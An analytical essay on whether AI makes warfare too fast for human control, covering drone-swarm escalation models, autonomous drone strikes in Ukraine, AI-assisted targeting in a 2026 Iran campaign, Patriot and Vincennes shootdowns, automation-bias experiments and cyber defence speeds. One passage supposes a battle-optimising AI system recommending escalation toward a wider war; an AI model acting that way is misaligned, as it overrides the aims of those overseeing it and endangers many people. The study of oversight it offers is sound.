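A game about drones in the South China Sea supports the idea that one side's restraint can help. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, two American research organisations, set the game six years in the future. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024), the United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines against China, and both powers deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines. The expert players concluded that America and its allies should adopt safety rules for such craft even if China refused or cheated. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argued that the United States would probably give up little, because it would likely program its craft that way anyway.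 In the model, such rules would lower one of the two factors but might not bring their product below 1.

### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

A computer can buy and sell the same contract thousands of times in a few seconds. Weapons have to travel, and they run out.

The supersonic missile in the earlier example takes 20 seconds to cover 10 nautical miles. If each side responds only when something hits it, three responses fit into a minute, and if each is 1.1 times as intense as the last, the intensity grows by a third. Responses every half second are plausible only if the forces are very close together or if each side reacts to a launch instead of an impact. Altmann and Sauer's example depends heavily on the two swarms being close together.

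Supplies limit the growth too. In 2016 the US Defense Department demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones called Perdix. Suppose two armed swarms of that size fight, each drone can attack once, and the first attack uses a single drone. With the model's numbers, the drones run out after about 16 seconds, when the responses are only about 20 times as strong as the first. That is too soon for the 93,000-fold growth, but both swarms are still lost before either commander knows why.

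Militaries also set the rules that determine the factor. The Ship Self-Defense System shoots at missiles, not at whoever launched them. If it fires at a false target, it wastes interceptors and may hit an innocent aircraft, but it does not attack the enemy's fleet, so the enemy's machines have much less to respond to. The risk of a spiral is far greater when software is also allowed to attack the source of the fire, as Trophy could if someone connected it to a gun. Altmann and Sauer note that militaries also have a selfish reason to keep people involved, because autonomous weapons could hit their own side faster than anyone could intervene. However, RAND's players changed their machines' settings mid-conflict.

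Incidents between forces under human control have often ended without escalating. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. The fighter's pilot died, and China held the American crew. In 2023 Russian pilots forced an American drone down into the Black Sea. Breaking Defense mentions both as examples of dangerous human behaviour, but neither led to war. People on both sides had time to decide that the incident was not worth a war, and the drone had no crew to avenge.

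War is also more dangerous than trading because no authority above the two militaries can halt both at once, and nobody can undo a sinking. The Chicago exchange could halt trading in its contract for everyone at the same moment, and after the market closed the exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. In a military clash, a swarm that paused on its own would be an easy target if the other side kept firing.

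### A fast start to a slow war

The limits on travel and supply matter much less for cyberattacks and electronic jamming, because signals move at close to the speed of light and software can send them repeatedly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that governments are already willing to automate retaliation in cyberspace. Its example is MonsterMind, a system that, according to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. Striking back automatically could feed a spiral of escalation, though blocking an attack would not do so by itself.

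Suppose that during a crisis, one side's software mistakes a radar fault for jamming and jams the other side's radars in return. The other side's software responds by jamming more frequencies. A minute later nobody has fired a shot, but each commander has lost sight of the rival's forces. People now take over and might have hours to decide what to do, but they know less than they did before, and each side has reason to fear that the jamming was the start of an attack. They could then start a war in which people order every shot, even though automated jamming led to it.

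Commanders with only minutes to act could also receive bad information. In an example from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an AI system reports that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land that connects Poland with Lithuania, and proposes several defences. With no time to verify the report, the commander may accept the system's assessment. The Center adds that a system built to win battles might favour escalation because it looks like the best immediate move, even if it leads to a wider war.

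This answers the objection that weapons are too slow and too few for a flash war, but it also makes speed a less important cause. If people have hours before the shooting starts, machine speed no longer explains why they fail to prevent it. Fear, missing information or anger over the first deaths would have to explain that failure instead. A limit on how quickly weapons may fire would also do nothing about the minute of jamming that began the crisis.

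## Is war really becoming too fast for people to follow?

The danger of a flash war depends on militaries letting machines make many more decisions than they do now. Some scholars doubt that this would work. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay jokes that war "at machine speed" will always be ten years away. Lindsay is a former US Navy intelligence officer who studies military technology at Georgia Tech.

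### Why automation might disappoint

Lindsay's argument comes from the economics of AI, which divides decision-making into data, prediction, decision and action. Machine learning automates prediction, which here means filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or whether a shape in a satellite photograph is a missile launcher. Someone still has to judge what to do with the prediction. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable.

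Good data and clear goals both depend on stable institutions. A ride-hailing company can automate routing and billing because maps follow a common standard and it has records of many earlier trips. Its goals are also clear. In war, the enemy hides, lies and changes tactics, and each war differs from the last, so old data can mislead. Generals, politicians and allies often disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Lindsay concludes that the conditions that lead to war are also bad for AI.

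He tests this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks suited to machine learning. War comes close to meeting only one, a tolerance for error, and even that doesn't hold in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. Another condition is that what the machine has to learn should not change quickly, so if AI makes war faster, war also becomes harder for AI to learn.

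One of the eight obstacles is outdated. It rules out tasks that need long chains of reasoning and wide background knowledge, but US planners now use Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to sort intelligence and set priorities among targets. Better models do less to reduce the other obstacles, such as an enemy who wants to fool them or a government that can't agree on its aims.

Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on its software. He argued that programmers would have to guess what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, that the enemy could change them on the day of battle, and that no test could reproduce a real attack. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in use. Parnas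 described programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. But a missile defence battle would last 30 to 90 minutes, which is too short for repairs.

Parnas gave good reasons to expect such a system to fail, but a government might still switch it on. Altmann and Sauer make a similar point about testing swarms. If Lindsay is right that AI copes badly with surprise, fast weapons will make more mistakes, so doubts about how well they work are also reasons to worry about using them.

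*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, objects instead that Western governments rely too heavily on the idea that uncrewed machines will decide future wars. In 2017, for example, a British intelligence analyst predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2024 the US military still had 1.28 million people on active duty. The article warns that governments are acting on such forecasts anyway, by shrinking their armies before machines can replace the soldiers. The British Army has 30 percent fewer soldiers than it did in 2000.

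The article predicts that human passions will make machine wars easier to start, harder to finish and just as messy, and that killing people will remain the objective because human suffering does most to change a government's mind. This is a strong argument against expecting quick, clean victories. But it doesn't show that people will be able to follow the fighting, because a war can last for years while its individual engagements last seconds. If machines make wars easier to start, that is another reason for mutual limits on reaction speed.

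### Two attacks by drones on their own

The first reported killing of soldiers by fully autonomous drones took place in eastern Ukraine, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, probably in mid-2024. New Scientist made it public only in June 2026, when it reported an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of a Ukrainian drone company. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they searched a set area and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target.

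People chose the area and the kinds of target, and the software chose which soldiers and vehicles to hit. The operators had no video and no way to intervene. Human pilots later used drones to check the results and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

The evidence is thin. The news site Glavnoe notes that Kokhanovskyy was not present, and there is no video of the attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the case as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy also says that the attack was a single test and that Ukraine never used the system more widely, because the defence ministry requires a person to take part in identifying and confirming targets.

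The second case has better evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. The drone was one of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras in the wreckage but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also found small Nvidia computers holding pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

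Operators had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station, and near the end of its flight the software picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators chose "a target category, not a victim". The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a building and blew up nearby, without reaching its target.

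Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products. Most of the other evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have a stake in the story. The Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukraine is testing similar systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths so far.

Neither attack needed machine speed. The quadcopters near Bakhmut covered their three to five kilometres at an average of 18 to 30 kilometres per hour, about the pace of a cyclist. A person watching a video feed could have had time to call off an attack on a truck. People were more likely left out because radio jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Lindsay gives this reason for some of the AI-guided drones in the war, in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Jamming also affects navigation. Another Russian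 drone, the V2U, compares its camera images with stored photographs of the ground, and Ukrainian intelligence thinks this is meant to reduce its dependence on satellite navigation, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

This complicates Lindsay's theory. He expects the disorder of war to hold automation back, but in Ukraine disorder in the airwaves gives both armies a reason to automate. On the other hand, recognising a propane tank is the sort of narrow, well-defined task he says machines can do, and the drone still hit the wrong place.

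The Bakhmut case also complicates the argument for speed limits. A required delay of 60 seconds would have changed nothing there, because nobody had a connection to the weapon. For weapons like these, a delay would help only if another rule required that someone be able to communicate with the weapon, and jamming makes such a rule hard to follow.

A person still chooses the target for most drones in this war. Meduza reports that until now armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto a target an operator has already picked. This automates the last part of the flight but not the decision to attack.

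### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The US used AI on a large scale to help select targets in its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Maven system, which takes in data from more than 150 sources, helped with the initial sorting of intelligence. Central Command, the headquarters running the war, said this let human analysts concentrate on verification.

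The software screened data and suggested and ranked targets, but officially it did not decide to attack any of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as promising that people will always make the final decisions. Cooper also said that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

The number of targets per day is easier to check. Central Command (CENTCOM) published running totals in three editions of its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and WDEF, a local television station, relayed another in *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. The averages below are approximate because most of the totals are given as "more than" a certain number.

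| Time since the start | Total targets | Average per day since the previous total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | Manson |
| 48 hours | 1,250 | 250 | WDEF |
| 13 days | 6,000 | 430 | CENTCOM |
| 29 days | 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
| 38 days | 13,000 | 220 | CENTCOM |

The first day was exceptional because planners could prepare its targets before the war, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the software finds new ones. Over the 38 days, the average was about 340 targets a day. That fits an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

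The number of targets handled in a day can rise without any single decision becoming faster, because many people can work at once. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, but each decision can take much longer than that. If checking a target takes two hours, a thousand checks take 2,000 hours, which 250 people can do in one eight-hour shift each.

Whether it rose that way depends on how many people were checking, and there is some reason for concern. CSET describes a demonstration several years ago in which a US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the number of targets was the same, each person was covering 100 times as many, and a target that once got 20 hours of staff time would get 12 minutes. The software presumably saves clerical work as well as thought, so the loss of human attention may be less than a hundredfold. These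 figures also don't measure how carefully people use the time they have left.

Cooper's "seconds" can also be misleading, because they apply only to parts of the process. Suppose a strike takes ten hours from the first clue to the explosion, and analysts spend six of those hours searching through data. Cutting the search to a few seconds makes it thousands of times faster, but the strike still takes about four hours, so the whole process is only two and a half times as fast. Crews still have to load bombs and aircraft have to fly. That may be why the start of the campaign was, by Cooper's account, only about double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, despite Maven's hundredfold saving in staff.

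Speed matters most for targets that appear unexpectedly or may soon move. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that forces attacked them in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). That is about 105 a day, or one every 14 minutes across the whole country. Caine did not say how long people had to decide on each target, so his figures don't show whether targeting in Iran reached machine speed. The Pentagon and Palantir, which makes Maven, refused to comment to Newsmax on how the system performed.

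In the clearest example of a faster engagement, AI gives pilots more time to think by warning them of threats sooner. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that AI cut the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to an estimate by the general in charge of Air Force special operations.

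A minimum delay would do little to limit the number of targets. If each strike had to be delayed by an hour, a force could delay a thousand strikes during the same hour and still carry them all out that day. Limiting the scale of the bombing would require a different rule, such as a minimum amount of human checking per target.

The Iran war also shows how Lindsay's concern about data applies to an army with excellent technology. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that a strike on the first day hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Nearly nine months later, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. If the reports are right, the software sorted the intelligence faster,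 but the intelligence was still out of date. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, also finds that military and intelligence organisations still struggle to combine their data.

Lindsay thinks the campaign supports his theory. His March 2026 article calls Maven and Claude tools for supporting decisions, and attributes the campaign's early success to decades of American investment in people and procedures. By September more than 100,000 US personnel were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), which at least fits his prediction that AI would make armies need people more. But his theory is hard to disprove if AI's successes are attributed to good institutions and its failures to the chaos of war. Iran was much weaker than the United States, so a long war against an equal enemy who could corrupt the data would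 be a fairer test.

### Did politics get faster too?

Iran lost its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war, and American forces declared their military objectives achieved in under 40 days. Yet by late November, O'Connor reports, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and effectively blocking the Strait of Hormuz. This does not fit the claim by Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, that a system that cuts the time from detection to destruction from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

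In July Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the military had hit most of the targets on its list, but the government still didn't have the result it wanted. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Lindsay would expect this, because finding targets faster with software doesn't determine what the war is for.

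Nothing in these accounts suggests that machines rushed a political decision. President Trump ordered the attack at a time of his choosing, and both governments have since had months to consider whether to stop. The fighting in Ukraine has lasted much longer. On this evidence, some military work has become much faster, but political decisions have not.

But both wars are poor tests of what would happen in a crisis between equals. The United States could choose when to start, and it had little reason to fear that Iran would destroy its forces first. Iran may have learned something different, because a government that has seen its leader die within 24 hours has a reason to give commanders, or machines, permission in advance to hit back without waiting for orders. That would remove a political decision from the crisis, even if no politician ever had to decide faster.

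### No known case of machines escalating against each other

None of these cases involves two automated systems escalating against each other. The quadcopters near Bakhmut attacked soldiers and a truck. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was heading for a petrol station. In Iran, software proposed targets to people. Even an automatic gun shooting down a self-guided drone would not be an example, because the exchange would normally end there.

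The lack of a case would be reassuring if there had been many chances for one. Even if autonomous forces from two rival states had met in 20 tense encounters without any escalating out of control, the risk per encounter could still be as high as 14 percent. At that rate, 20 encounters in a row would pass without this happening about one time in 20. The Ukrainian and Russian tests included no encounters of this kind. They used small numbers of drones against people and buildings, in a war that both governments were already fighting as hard as they could.

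A spiral in such a war might also be hard to notice. If two groups of drones with no radio link and no video destroyed each other over a front line, their owners would find wreckage but might never learn which side's software had fired first.

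## Does a person in the loop keep control when only seconds remain?

Governments often answer worries about fast weapons by promising that a person will approve each attack. To judge the situation, that person needs situational awareness, which the American engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

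Each level depends on the one before, so when time is short, the operator loses the last level first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she needs 2 seconds to read a symbol on a screen, 5 more to work out what the object probably is, and another 5 to predict where it is going. With 8 seconds, she can work out what the object probably is but can't predict where it is going. With 4 seconds, she has read the machine's label but has nothing to check it against.

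ARI describes a person with only seconds to decide as in the loop "in name only". Its example is an intelligence officer on a destroyer whose software reports with 94 percent confidence that an armed boat is closing on an aircraft carrier. She has time to read the number, but not to ask whether the radio signal came from the boat in the satellite picture or whether the software's training data included that type of hull. Even if the 94 percent is accurate, an officer who approves 50 such recommendations will approve three wrong ones on average.

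### One minute in Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. They believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen aboard.

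The official British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had about one minute to decide, whereas ARI's figure is under ten seconds. It also concluded that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as the jet's path changed. More time would therefore probably have saved the airmen. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

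The crew also had little information to check the machine against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and could not see the wider airspace. They had not loaded one of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the airmen.

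*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found the battery's crew had followed existing procedures and were not negligent. The battery shot down an allied jet even though a person was in the loop and followed the rules.

Less than two weeks later, another Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes both accidents to a mix of human and machine failures. An automated decision aid made the first error, and crews habitually relied on the automatic settings.

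### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. The ship's sensors collected accurate data on an Iranian airliner, but the crew believed something else and shot the aircraft down, killing about 290 people. The timeline below comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

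| Time (UTC) | Distance in nautical miles | What the aircraft was doing | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Climbing after take-off | Detected it on radar |
| 06:50 | 40 | Climbing | Reported an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | Climbing | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 | Passing 10,000 feet, still climbing | Held fire |
| 06:53 | 15 to 16 | Climbing | Soon began reporting a descent |
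| 06:54:05 | 9 | Above 13,000 feet | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | At 13,500 feet | Missiles hit |

Just over seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he fired, and Central Command estimated that he effectively had less than a minute to decide. For most of that time he was concentrating on a gun battle with Iranian speedboats, during which one of his guns jammed and the ship heeled over in a hard turn.

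The crew made two main errors. First, an operator thought the airliner was sending an identification code that Iranian F-14s used. The airliner was sending a civilian code, and the other code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. Second, another operator later reported that the aircraft was losing height while his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread information to fit that expectation.

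The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the report of a descent without looking at the display in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to colleagues he trusted.

The equipment was partly to blame. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that when Rogers asked about the aircraft, he used a track number that the computer had reassigned to an American jet. He was told that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the jet.

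*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The official investigation found instead that Aegis accurately measured the aircraft's height, speed and position but could not identify its type, so people had to decide what it was.

More time might have helped by giving somebody a chance to ask the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, what he thought. He had concluded from the aircraft's steady climb that it was an airliner, and he kept quiet because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. But the airliner was covering about six miles a minute, so another minute would have brought it within about three miles of the Vincennes, far too close if it had been a fighter.

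The crew could also have used the time they had better, since reading the altitude on a console takes only a moment. Rogers held fire at 20 miles, partly because the aircraft was not giving off the radar signals he expected from a fighter. By the time he fired, about two minutes later, his information had become worse. The head of Central Command thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely to have determined the decision to fire.

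The Vincennes case suggests that a person with a few minutes and good data can still make the wrong decision. It doesn't show that a machine would have done better, though. Software programmed to fire at any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles would have shot the airliner down earlier.

### How readily people follow a machine

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries to study how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Accidents can't show this, because nobody investigates the attacks that an operator rightly called off. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that was right or wrong at random, supposedly from an AI or a human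 analyst, and could change their answer.

They changed it 23 percent of the time. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after advice from the AI, with an estimated chance of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

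Switching can be a reasonable choice rather than a sign of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it properly. Participants were right only about 53 percent of the time in practice rounds, where guessing would have given 50 percent, so they had good reason to take advice. They switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds gave them less time and also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time.

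Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey, using only trials where participants could verify the answer by eye. Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of all these trials, including those where the advice was right, against 9.0 percent for the comparison group. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates were about 8 and 18 percent when the advice was wrong.

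The bigger problem, according to Kahn and colleagues, was "algorithm aversion", or rejecting good advice from a machine, which they found in about 45 percent of trials in both groups. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include many rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about four in nine came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516. Including rounds where the cadet already agreed also means that the rates for wrong advice probably understate how often people gave in when the AI contradicted them.

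*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came much closer to real targeting by testing 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system used to recommend targets. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky describes what is apparently the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers rather than the system, but more detailed information eliminated this difference.

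Shereshevsky found no automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming it without evidence, though he cautions that this is only one study. The study is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a computer. But people who trust a machine less than an officer could still miss the machine's mistakes if they approve too many recommendations from both. One of Schneier's readers also wondered whether the participants were more careful because researchers were watching.

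Training and experience may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects people to trust a new technology too much at first and sometimes too little later, even as it improves. Teamwork also matters, because extra seconds help less if nobody uses them to ask a question. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes an experiment in which flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often, and talked less before deciding, than crews who used a paper checklist.

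A more reliable machine can make its human checker less useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose one machine is wrong 10 percent of the time and its alert operator catches 80 percent of the errors, so 2 percent of its outputs are still wrong after checking. A better machine is wrong 1 percent of the time, but its bored operator catches only 10 percent of the errors, so 0.9 percent are still wrong. The second arrangement is safer, but almost entirely because the machine makes fewer errors.

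### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The shortest reported review times come from Gaza, where the reviewers were not responding to an incoming missile. Israel used Lavender to mark people as suspected militants and Gospel to recommend targets such as buildings. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* quoted by one of Schneier's readers, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. The passage adds that, by some reports, many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

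Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, also says that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on verification. She works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They cite a Washington Post investigation and attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

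The Israeli military says its procedures require several steps to confirm that a target is military and to limit harm to civilians, and that only a commander can decide to use force. Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal expert who has taken part in deliberations over attacks, told SIGNAL Media that a team of experts weighs the intelligence, the risks, the military benefit and the legality of an attack. He said commanders may disregard Gospel's recommendations.

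These accounts could all be partly true. Mimran was speaking about Gospel, while the 20-second figure concerns Lavender. An operator might also spend 20 seconds on just one of several steps. Neither a written procedure, which shows what reviewers are supposed to do, nor stories from some operators can show what was typical. Records of how long each review took and how many recommendations reviewers rejected would be much better evidence.

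If the 20-second figure is right, the short review time was a choice. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, which 50 people working eight-hour days could finish in a month. An army in a hurry might not want to spare that many people.

Shereshevsky is more concerned that AI can find far more lawful targets than people can, a problem that careful review of each target wouldn't solve. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find more targets. In his example, a human team finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. Attacking all of the AI system's targets could be legal and still cause far more destruction. Judgement therefore includes deciding whether a lawful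 attack is worth making, and an operator who only checks whether the software is right never considers that.

### Two standards for human control

Campaigners for a treaty want "meaningful human control" over weapons. Hehir takes this to require a person clearly responsible for every targeting decision, legal and ethical review before a system enters service, proof that it is reliable, and strict limits on where, when and how it operates. US policy, set out in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

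The American wording leaves more room for a weapon to act without anyone approving the particular attack. ARI acknowledges the directive's useful safeguards on testing, displays and operator control, but objects that it never specifies what counts as judgement. A military could comply by having an operator approve a recommendation after only skimming it, or by letting the machine act with no approval at all. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets to people, so it would not apply to an American equivalent of Lavender.

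Under the American standard, the officers who wrote the Patriot's rules and the crew who approved the launch could both claim to have exercised judgement. Hehir's standard would require more scrutiny of the system, such as whether anyone had verified that it could tell a missile from a descending jet. But her list doesn't set a minimum time for a decision either, so a reviewer could be clearly responsible for a strike and still have only 20 seconds to think about it.

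### Is a hurried check worth having?

ARI argues that approval without time achieves little. This is right about the later levels of awareness, because an operator who only has time to read a label can't judge what it means. But a glance sometimes catches an obvious error, such as a target marker on an ambulance, and requiring a signature may make officers more cautious about which system they use.

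A hurried person can also reject good recommendations. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right, and a reviewer catches 40 of the 50 errors but also rejects 95 good recommendations. If the machine is proposing buildings to bomb, the review is probably worthwhile, because the 40 errors might have killed families and the army can reconsider the 95 valid targets. If it is warning of missiles about to hit a ship, failing to fire at 95 real missiles could be a disaster. This is another reason to treat missile defence differently from attacks, as ARI does.

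The Tornado and Vincennes shootdowns suggest that operators need time, but that time alone is not enough. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute but no good second source of information. On the Vincennes, a second source was available on almost every console, but the captain's advisers didn't look at it. A rule that gives operators more time would do more good if it also gave them an independent source to check and someone whose job was to disagree.

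### Judging before the weapon is switched on

People can also exercise judgement earlier, as officers do when they set the Ship Self-Defense System's firing rules. An officer who spends a week deciding what a weapon may attack, and where, may think more carefully than one who has ten seconds to approve a shot. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that AI could ideally take over technical details, leaving people more time for larger choices such as how to comply with the law of war.

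The Tornado inquiry supports this argument. The Patriot's computer used broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the inquiry board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. The board also blamed the rules for firing in self-defence, the crew's training and the planning of flight routes. People had settled all of these before the jet appeared, when they had far more than a minute to think.

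But people had also chosen those broad criteria in advance, and they can only set limits for situations they expect. Nobody had planned for a friendly jet with a silent transponder descending at the wrong angle in front of a battery with poor communications. The same problem arises in a crisis between rivals. An officer can decide in advance which ships a weapon may attack, but can't know then whether the other side will have offered to stop shooting by the time the weapon attacks.

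Limits set early also work only if someone keeps them up to date, because an area that is empty of civilians in the morning may contain a bus in the afternoon. The longer a weapon operates on old instructions, the more its users need a way to call it back.

Rules set in advance can also give crews more time to decide. Officers could have written a rule telling Patriot crews to hold fire on a suspected anti-radiation missile until its flight path showed it was not an aircraft. This would have put the crew in more danger from a real missile. But according to the British inquiry, the Tornado would probably have stopped looking like a missile after even a short wait.

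## Does cyber defence need to be faster than people?

Waiting a little longer would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, but in a computer network the same delay can give an intruder time to steal files.

Cyber operations are the clearest case of machine speed, because travel time and supplies hardly limit them. A signal in an optical fibre can travel from Washington to Beijing in under a tenth of a second. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, so an attacker can run one program against thousands of computers without using it up.

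Many attacks already run automatically. The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) describes a campaign in which thieves hijacked access to an AI model and sent it nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, about 1,700 a second.

### How fast are intruders and defenders?

Most measurements come from companies that investigate break-ins and sell protection against them. In their annual threat reports, CrowdStrike (2026) and ReliaQuest (2026) measure "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another part of the network. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives figures from Google's Mandiant investigators on how long intruders go unnoticed. Microsoft (2026) estimates how soon attackers develop a way to exploit a newly discovered software flaw, and SecurityWeek reports Verizon's figures on how long organisations take to fix flaws.

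| What the clock measures | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average criminal breakout | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Average breakout, in another company's cases | 34 minutes | ReliaQuest |
| Fastest breakout | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Containing an intruder with automation | 4 minutes | ReliaQuest |
| Containing an intruder by hand | Up to 16 hours | ReliaQuest |
| From discovering a flaw to weaponising it (median) | Under 24 hours | Microsoft |
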